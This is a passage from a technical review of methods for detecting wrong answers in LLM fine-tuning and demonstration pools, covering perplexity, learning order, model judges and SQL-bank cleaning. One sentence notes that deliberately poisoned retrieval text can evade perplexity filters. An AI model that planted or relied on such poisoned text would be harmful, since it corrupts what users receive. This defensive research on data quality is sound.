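They applied every method to four widely used datasets. For each cleaned version, they first trained Llama-3-8B on the preferred responses and then used direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. They scored the resulting models' responses with a separate reward model, trained to predict how much people would like a response. They also used GPT-4o to compare each model's responses to 200 test prompts with those of a model trained on the uncleaned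 data.

The difficulty method used the perplexity version of the score. It removed preferred responses with scores above 1 and then a share of those with the lowest scores, so it treated easy examples as the ones to lose. The table gives average rewards for this method and two others that also remove examples:

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
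| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Difficulty of the preferred response | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Gap in difficulty between the two responses | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Majority vote of six reward models | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |

Selecting by the difficulty of the preferred response did worse than no cleaning on all four datasets, and it ranked last of the 13 methods on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. It did this poorly even though Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the low-scoring examples and reported the best result.

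The gap method subtracts the rejected response's difficulty score from the preferred one's and removes the pairs with the smallest differences. It performed better than the simpler method on every dataset and better than no cleaning on two. Because both responses answer the same prompt, subtracting their scores probably cancels some of the variation between prompts, as comparing two answers to the same question does in a demonstration pool.

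Voting among six reward models, a form of checking by agreement, had the highest average reward on every dataset. This measure may favor voting because the scores also came from a reward model, although not one of the six. When GPT-4o compared the responses, voting came first only on HelpSteer2 but still did well on the other three datasets. The difficulty method again came last on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback.

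Nobody knows which preferences in these datasets are wrong, as Yeh and Li acknowledge, so the benchmark can't measure how many errors a method catches. The low rewards could mean that selecting for difficulty keeps bad responses or, more simply, that the method throws away good, straightforward ones. Either way, the benchmark doesn't support using the score to clean noisy data.

### Random junk in a clean pool

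Likelihood is very good at detecting text that makes no sense. Wang and colleagues added 5% random junk to a clean pool of training examples and used Marin-8B to score 300 examples of each kind. All the junk examples had higher perplexity than the clean ones (an AUROC of 1), so a filter that removes high-perplexity text could separate the two perfectly.

Anyone who selected difficult examples by keeping the 5% of this pool with the highest perplexity would train only on junk. Wang and colleagues use this example to argue that a high loss can come either from knowledge the model hasn't absorbed or from text with nothing in it to learn, and that a single loss value isn't enough to tell which.

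Their experiment used perplexity, and the instruction-following difficulty score might do better. If junk is about equally unpredictable with and without the instruction, the ratio of the two losses is close to 1. For example, if the loss is 9.1 with the instruction and 9.0 without it, the ratio is 1.01 and the rule discards the junk. But if the loss with the instruction drops to 8.9, the ratio is 0.99 and the junk goes to the top of the list. The cutoff at 1 therefore offers some protection, but it may depend on very small differences in loss.

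Wang and colleagues' alternative measures, at each layer, how far the model's hidden states when it reads the given response are from those when it reads a response it wrote itself. Differences in the early layers should mostly reflect wording and format, while differences in the late layers should also reflect content. They use the early differences to predict the late ones across the whole pool, then score each example by how much its actual late difference exceeds the prediction. An unfamiliar fact should score high. Junk produces very large early differences, so its predicted late difference is also large, and its actual late difference falls below the prediction. Junk ranked below 99.7% of the clean examples.

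This solves the problem for junk, but a plausible false statement also contains content that the model hasn't absorbed. "Tissues are the smallest unit of the organ" has as much structure as the correct sentence, and the method doesn't test whether it is true. Perplexity's success on junk also doesn't extend to deliberately planted text, which can have normal perplexity. In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found whole-text perplexity ineffective at detecting such text.

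### What the order of learning reveals

A better way to tell hard examples from wrong ones, taken from research on noisy labels, is to watch how their losses change during training. The small-loss rule treats examples whose loss falls early as probably correct. *ChronoSelect* (2025) traces this rule to Arpit and colleagues (2017), who found that neural networks learn simple patterns from clean data before they memorise the labels that break those patterns.

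The reason is that correct answers support one another. If a model is learning addition, each correct sum helps it predict the others. A wrong sum fits no general rule, so the model has to memorise it separately. These made-up losses show the effect:

| Example | Before training | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, right answer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Hard, right answer | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
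| Wrong answer | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.01 |

Before training, a hard but correct example and a wrong one can't be told apart by their loss. Early in training, their losses differ widely, and the loss on the wrong answer may even rise as the model learns the rule that answer breaks. By the end, the model has memorised all the examples, so loss no longer separates the two.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, observed this order in small language models trained from scratch. One model learned four-digit addition from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had wrong answers. By step 4,000, it gave the correct sum for almost all the mislabelled examples, although it had never seen those sums in training. After step 5,000, it began to produce the wrong answers from the training data, and by the end it reproduced nearly all of them while still adding correctly on new problems.

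Even then, about half of the predictions that Du and colleagues read from the third of the model's four layers matched the correct sum, and about a tenth matched the memorised wrong answer. By the final layer, the wrong answer had replaced the correct one almost every time. This is another case in which a model's hidden states contain information that its output probabilities don't show.

A single score from a finished model misses the signal in the middle column of the table. If the model has never trained on the pool, its losses match the first column, where unfamiliar right answers resemble wrong ones. If it has trained on the pool for a long time, they match the last column. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) shows the transition in text classification, where noisy examples had higher losses than clean ones during training, but the two groups' losses grew more alike as training went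 on. *Differential-informed Sample Selection Accelerates Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) found a similar convergence in a model that matches images with captions, and therefore concluded that neither a loss threshold nor a Gaussian mixture could separate the groups precisely.

Networks don't always fit right answers before wrong ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 112, like hours on a clock. Early in training, the networks fitted wrong answers slightly faster than right ones, and a three-layer network did the same with handwritten digits. Liu and Lu suggest that each wrong label can have a stronger effect on the network than each right one when every update uses the whole dataset. People normally train language models on small batches, so this result is a reason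 to check the order on a verified sample rather than abandon the filtering rule.

When the rule is used during training, early mistakes can also reinforce themselves, because the model chooses the examples it learns from and what it learns determines its next choice. Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025) call this a vicious cycle in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*. On TREC, a set of questions that models sort by type, they found that the small-loss rule's precision (the share of selected examples with correct labels) fell from 81% with 20% random label noise to 60% with 40% noise.

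They find the errors before training the final model, using two small sets of extra weights attached to a language model. One set can change quickly at first and slowly later, so it mainly learns the clean examples, while the other does the reverse and absorbs the wrong labels. An example counts as clean if its loss is lower with the first set than with the second. Each example therefore has its own threshold, so hard questions aren't held to the same one as easy questions. Precision on TREC stayed above 99% at both noise levels. But the method also trains on examples for which GPT-4o agrees with the given label, so the order of learning alone doesn't account for this result.

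One could apply this idea to a pool of demonstrations by briefly fine-tuning a copy of an open model on the pool and recording how far each answer's loss falls. A safer version trains the copy on half of the pool and scores the other half, then swaps the halves, so that the model can't lower an example's loss by memorising it. This should work best when one right answer helps to predict another, as in classification or arithmetic. It will probably help much less with a pool of unrelated facts, because learning that a streaming service was Tidal doesn't help a model predict "cells" as the answer to a question about organs.

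## Checking answers by other means

The answer loss measures how likely a model is to write a given answer. One can also show the model the question and the answer and ask whether the answer is right, yes or no. The two methods can disagree even for the same model, as hidden states and output probabilities did on ARC-Challenge.

### Writing an answer and judging it

"Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both right answers to a question about blocked blood flow to the heart, but people write the first far more often. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, use this example to explain why a good judge should accept both answers even though a model is much more likely to write one than the other. The probability that a model writes an answer depends on whether the answer is right, but also on how common its wording is and how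 many other right answers the question has.

They derive a correction from an idealised agent. Asked for a right answer, it never gives one it believes is wrong, and asked for a wrong answer, it never gives one it believes is right. For this agent,

odds that y is right = r × P(y | asked for a right answer) / P(y | asked for a wrong answer)

The factor r allows for the agent favouring y's wording more in one situation than in the other. Rodriguez and colleagues set it to 1, an assumption they admit is hard to check. Here is an example with made-up probabilities:

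| Answer | Asked for a noble gas | Asked for a wrong answer | Odds of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.30 | 0.001 | 300 to 1 |
| Oganesson | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 to 1 |
| Hydrogen (wrong) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 to 5 |

The model is ten times as likely to write "hydrogen" as "oganesson", but the correction ranks "hydrogen" last. A version that needs less compute divides by the answer's unconditional probability instead, which gives PMI.

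The researchers tested both versions on sets of right and wrong answers to the same prompt. The table gives average AUROCs, with the model's own yes-or-no judgement in the last column:

| Task | Model | Probability of writing the answer | Corrected with PMI | Corrected with the wrong-answer prompt | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | Gemma-2-9B | 0.575 | 0.810 | 0.645 | 0.784 |
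| Python programs | Gemma-4-31B | 0.657 | 0.729 | 0.711 | 0.908 |
| Members of a category | Gemma-2-9B | 0.669 | 0.777 | 0.812 | 0.949 |

Judging was much better than raw probability on all three tasks. It also clearly beat the corrected scores on two of them, so common wording explains only part of the gap.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to likelihood. Rodriguez and colleagues chose tasks on which judging answers works better than writing them. They also used the total log-probability, which penalises long answers, and made the correct programs look unusual by putting their variable names in capitals. But every AUROC compares answers to the same prompt, so differences in question difficulty can't lower likelihood's AUROC as they would if answers to different prompts were pooled.

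A judge can rank answers well and still misclassify many of them because its cut-off is wrong. On the instruction task, Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.784, but choosing the more probable of "yes" and "no" gave the right verdict only 59.7% of the time. It therefore makes sense to record the probability of "yes" and set the cut-off on a verified sample.

Rodriguez and colleagues also trained models to rank answers by corrected probability in the same order as their own judgements. On the Python task, this raised the corrected score's AUROC from 0.729 to 0.942, compared with 0.845 for ordinary fine-tuning. That could help someone who already has right and wrong answers to train on, but it is a lot of work if the judge alone scores 0.908.

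### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how the gap between writing and judging arises. They invented 150 facts, such as a drug called Hoibalbali that cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They fine-tuned eight open models, two sizes from each of four families, on these sentences and tested the models during training.

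The models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. When the researchers changed the facts and trained on the new versions, the models wrote the new answers but still accepted the old ones as well. A judge may therefore accept an outdated answer in a pool, particularly if its training included no statement that the answer had stopped being true.

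They also tested commercial models on share-index closing values, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT-5.4 produced the right answer 45% of the time and judged statements correctly 73% of the time, averaged over true and false ones. Guessing could account for nearly all of this gap, because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time. A model that correctly judged statements about every fact it could produce, and guessed on the rest, would score 45% + 55%/2 = 72.5%. The same calculation gives 82.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 83%.

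On average, these results give little sign that the models recognised facts they couldn't recall, but they do show an advantage for judging when the training data covers the facts moderately well. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced only half the scores, but it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. That averages 84%, compared with the 75% it would get by knowing half the scores and guessing on the rest. Judging probably helps most with such facts, but it can't do much for facts that hardly appear in the training data.

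### Judges that accept too much

A filter needs a judge that rejects wrong answers, but many judges rarely reject anything. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judge one another's feedback. People had checked the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

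Majority voting, which did well in the preference-data benchmark, rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback here, because most of the judges had the same bias. Rejecting an item whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected raised this to 30.9%. The threshold of four came from the human labels, so this rule also needs a verified sample.

The newer models in Davidson and colleagues' tests were less biased, though on a different task. This table applies several judges' rates to the earlier pool of 1,000 examples with 200 wrong answers:

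| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers discarded | Wrong answers discarded | Noise left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical single judge, student feedback | 96% | 25% | 32 | 50 | 16% |
| Four objections out of 14, student feedback | 95.5% | 30.9% | 36 | 62 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, facts | 82% | 64% | 144 | 128 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, facts | 82% | 83% | 144 | 166 | 5% |

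The agreeable judge and a likelihood filter with an AUROC of 0.67 both left 16% noise in the pool, but the filter discarded more right answers, 128 in all.

Letting a model reason for longer doesn't reliably fix the bias. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, it accepted more true statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61%, down from 64%). GPT-5.4 mini's rejection rate for false statements fell from 54% to 43%. The larger Gemini models hardly changed.

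A biased judge can still be useful for estimating how noisy a pool is. If a share g of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share a of right answers and rejects a share b of wrong ones, then

share accepted = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − b)

If a judge with a = 0.96 and b = 0.25 accepts 93% of a pool, then g is (0.93 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 0.86. About 14% of the answers are therefore wrong, twice the share the judge rejected. Because the judge is so weak, a change of one percentage point in the share accepted moves the estimate by nearly five points. Jain and colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to all 14 judges at once and estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 points. Such an estimate would help in choosing how many answers to remove, though it doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

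The rates a and b come from human labels, which contain mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that such rates measure agreement with the annotator, and that the annotator's errors carry over into anything calculated from the rates.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding a second judge helps less if both accept the same falsehoods. In Davidson and colleagues' basketball test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false score in 17.2% of cases, 2.3 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. For share-index values, they did so in 3.0% of cases, 3.3 times the rate expected from independent errors. Some of this overlap must come from old or obscure facts that are hard for any model, rather than a shared false belief. Either way, the second judge catches fewer of the first one's misses than expected from their separate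 accuracies.

A judge has the same problem as a likelihood filter, because both depend on what the model has learned. If a model has learned that BMW makes the B58, it will probably write "BMW" and also accept it as an answer. Judging removes the effect of common wording, but it can't supply a missing fact or correct a false one.

### Solving the question again

Another option is to hide the given answer, have a model answer the question itself, and compare the two answers. This keeps the given answer from influencing the model's own. It takes more compute than scoring likelihood, because the model has to generate text, often several times.

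*RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) cleans fine-tuning data by comparing each given answer with the model's own answers. The model answers each question twice, once directly and once after rounds of reasoning and reflection. If both answers are consistent with the given one, the example counts as clean. Otherwise, the model writes a replacement answer using similar clean examples. Of these replacements, the method keeps only the half with the lowest average loss.

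Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on data with 30% wrong answers lowered its MMLU score from 65.3 to 59.5, but fine-tuning on the cleaned data raised it to 68.2. With 70% wrong answers, the scores were 37.3 without cleaning and 67.6 with it. In the 30% case, skipping the comparison step lowered the score from 68.2 to 65.3, and keeping all the replacements regardless of loss lowered it to 65.7. Likelihood therefore helped, but it was used to score answers the model had just written, which is the easier task.

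Luo and colleagues also had the model pick out the clean examples by itself, and concluded that language models can't identify noise effectively. That conclusion seems too strong, because training on the examples the model picked beat training on the unfiltered data in 9 of 15 settings, although it did worse than not fine-tuning at all in 14 of the 15.

*RobustFT* is an early example of this approach, which is still in use. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) had three commercial models write the correct label for each example rather than judge the existing one. It took a majority vote, and a person then checked a random 500 of the examples with inconsistent labels.

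Agreement works well only on questions the model can answer. In the *Inside-Out* experiments, the models gave no right answer in 1,000 attempts for 56% of the questions, on average. An agreement filter would discard every correct example for these questions, even with more attempts. It would also keep many wrong answers that the model gives often. If a model wrongly answers "BMW" 76% of the time, at least two of three fresh attempts will agree on "BMW" about 85% of the time.

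The remaining examples therefore tend to be the ones the model could already solve, which are probably the least useful as demonstrations. This may be why Bodner found no benefit from deleting examples whose labels didn't match the model's predictions. The problem is much smaller in reading-comprehension pools, where the answer is in the passage.

### Combining agreement with a self-rating

*Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chen and Mueller, 2024) combines the two approaches above. For each example, the model writes several new answers, and a comparison step measures how closely they agree in meaning with the given one. The model also rates its confidence that the given answer is good. A weighted mix of agreement and confidence should be more informative than the rating alone, since in one of the paper's examples GPT-3.5 gave both the right and the wrong answer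 four points out of five.

They corrupted 20% of the training data in three datasets and removed the less confident half of each. In a further step, the fine-tuned model wrote new answers, which replaced the old ones when the original model was at least 80% confident that they were better. The table shows test accuracy:

| Dataset | Model | No cleaning | Filtered | Filtered and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
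| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | Llama-2-7B | 49.9 | 59.9 | 71.4 |
| SQuAD | GPT-3.5 | 64.5 | 81.5 | 81.9 |
| Emails (sorting by theme) | Llama-2-7B | 50.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Emails | GPT-3.5 | 43.0 | 46.7 | 56.3 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | Llama-2-7B | 44.7 | 47.4 | 50.5 |
| DROP | GPT-3.5 | 56.8 | 71.7 | 73.0 |

Since only a fifth of the data was wrong, at least three-fifths of the removed examples were clean. Fine-tuning worked despite this loss, but prompting from a small demonstration pool might not. The gains were largest on SQuAD and DROP, where the wrong answers were random sentences from the passage, so they often looked nothing like a normal short answer. On emails, where the wrong answers came from other emails, filtering alone helped little and correction helped more.

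### Training a model to correct labels

Kang, Son and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained GPT-2-large to read ten labelled demonstrations at once and write out the corrected labels. They assumed that a tenth of the data had verified labels and used that tenth for training. They tested the method on three classification tasks: detecting paraphrases, grading film reviews on a five-point scale, and finding hate speech in tweets.

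When half the labels were wrong and TopK selected the demonstrations, correction raised GPT-Neo-2.7B's accuracy from 52.5% to 67.4% on paraphrases, from 26.4% to 36.2% on reviews and from 50.3% to 64.0% on tweets. After correction, all three scores were close to those with clean labels.

With 10% of the film review labels wrong, only 67% of the corrected labels matched the true ones, so the corrector added more errors than it removed. Yet accuracy rose from 33.6% to 36.8%. A likely reason is that the corrector's wrong labels were mostly close to the true label, such as "good" for "great", while the artificial errors could turn "great" into "terrible". If so, the number of wrong labels is a poor measure of the harm they do.

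The method needs a fixed list of labels and hundreds of verified examples. Someone with that many verified examples could instead use only those as demonstrations, at least when it doesn't matter much whether demonstrations closely match the test question. The method also doesn't extend easily to free-text answers, where a small model like GPT-2 would have to supply the missing fact.

### Cleaning a bank of database queries

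When an answer is code, one can check it by running it. In *Know Your Context Bank*, Li, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) combined this check with model judges to clean BIRD, a collection of questions paired with queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. Systems that turn questions into SQL often take their demonstrations from such collections.

Two judges, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each saw a question, its query and the result of running the query. The procedure removed an example only if both judges agreed that the query didn't do what the question asked. At least one judge found fault with 331 of the 1,534 examples in BIRD's development set, but the procedure removed only 97 on this basis.

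Running a query exposes some errors. For instance, a query that compares a percentage with a fraction may return nothing when the question implies that there are matches. But a query that selects Lake County for a question about Alameda runs without an error, so a judge still has to read the question. Li and colleagues give no results for the judges without the query output, so it isn't clear how much running the queries contributed.

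Examples can also be checked against one another. A smaller model, trained on the judges' labels, scores pairs of examples from the same database for conflict. The judges then examine the suspicious pairs and settle some of them with a list of ten rules. In one pair, both questions were about how many users had earned a badge, but one query counted badges awarded and the other counted distinct users. The first query would count a user twice if they had earned the badge twice, so the rule is to keep the second.

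Together the checks removed 1,332 of the 6,980 training examples, or 19%. The great majority came from judging examples one at a time.

An independent expert audit had covered 1,821 of the same questions, including 343 of the 1,332 that were removed. The experts had corrected the SQL in 317 of those 343, which is the 92.4% that the paper reports. They had corrected only 45.6% of the audited questions overall, so the higher rate among the removed ones is strong evidence that the removals were sound, although the audit didn't cover most of them.

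The judges still missed most of the faulty queries. The experts corrected about 830 of the 1,821 queries, and the judges caught roughly 38% of those while removing under 3% of the others. About 35% of the audited examples they kept had SQL that the experts had corrected, so the remaining pool was not clean. Even so, a likelihood score with bell-curve distributions would need an AUROC of about 0.88 to do as well at the same cut-off, which is far better than most of the results for raw likelihood.

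Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the cleaned examples and on a random selection of the same size. The cleaned set gave higher accuracy after each of four passes through the data, by 2.6 points on average. They ran each version only once, and repeated runs vary by about 1.3 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

They also tried deleting examples on the conflict score alone, without judges, but this gave no gain over its control (−0.1 points). In 94% of the deletions from the development set, the example that triggered the deletion answered a different question. The score worked well for finding pairs worth examining but poorly for choosing what to delete, and much the same is true of likelihood.

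The researchers also drew demonstrations from a cleaned collection of 1,501 examples. Three of these demonstrations raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 76.8% to 99.0% on reworded questions from the collection, but only from 76.0% to 79.0% when about three-quarters of a question's logic was new. The researchers didn't run the same test with the uncleaned examples, so it isn't clear how much the cleaning contributed.

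Another experiment paired queries that were both defensible but followed different conventions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 66.7% when the demonstrations followed the test question's convention, 60.8% with a mixture of the two, 58.3% with no demonstrations and 53.3% with the opposite convention. Every demonstration in that test would pass a check for correctness, so a maintainer also has to choose a convention and apply it throughout.

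Judging also took work from a human expert, who helped refine the judges' instructions over fourteen rounds. In 16% to 21% of the suspicious pairs, a model call failed to return a usable reply. Li and colleagues kept both examples in those cases, which is the safer choice.

### Deciding what to check first

Human review is the slowest check. Jain and colleagues estimate that annotating five models' feedback took 200 hours. For about 5,060 items, that is 2.4 minutes each. At that rate, a pool of 1,000 examples would take about 40 hours, so most people will want to check only part of it.

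Likelihood is a sensible way to choose that part and takes little compute. It is less useful for deciding what to send to a simple yes-or-no judge, because one verdict from an open model takes about as much compute as one likelihood score. It is better to judge everything and use the likelihood ordering only for slower checks, such as long reasoning, repeated solving and human review.

In the pool of 1,000 with 200 wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.67, the half with the highest losses contains about 139 of the errors. If a slow judge rejects 64% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones, checking only that half would catch 89 errors and wrongly reject 65 right answers. Checking the whole pool would catch 128 and wrongly reject 144. The smaller check therefore finds about 70% of the errors the judge could find. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the loss. In practice, a judge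 probably misses many of the low-loss errors, so checking only the high-loss half may find a larger share.

No published study seems to have used answer loss to order a pool of demonstrations and then had a judge or a person check the answers. The nearest evidence comes from other scores or other data. The MMLU audit used signals based on model probabilities and found flawed questions faster than random inspection, but its sample contained only nine flawed questions. Li and colleagues used a conflict score to choose pairs for their judges. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses language models to direct human reviewers to the likeliest errors in two sets of English sentences translated into logic, where about 42% of the items contained mistakes, and reports that this substantially reduced the cost of review. That is encouraging, but the order came from models' assessments of the items, which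 may be much better than likelihood at identifying errors.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order of review should depend on the chance of an error and also on how much harm the error would do, whether a reviewer can fix it and how long that would take. In a demonstration pool, the examples that TopK retrieves most often do the most harm if they are wrong, so it makes sense to review them earlier.

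Reviewers should still spend some of their time on randomly chosen low-loss answers, because popular misconceptions would come last in a list sorted from highest loss to lowest.
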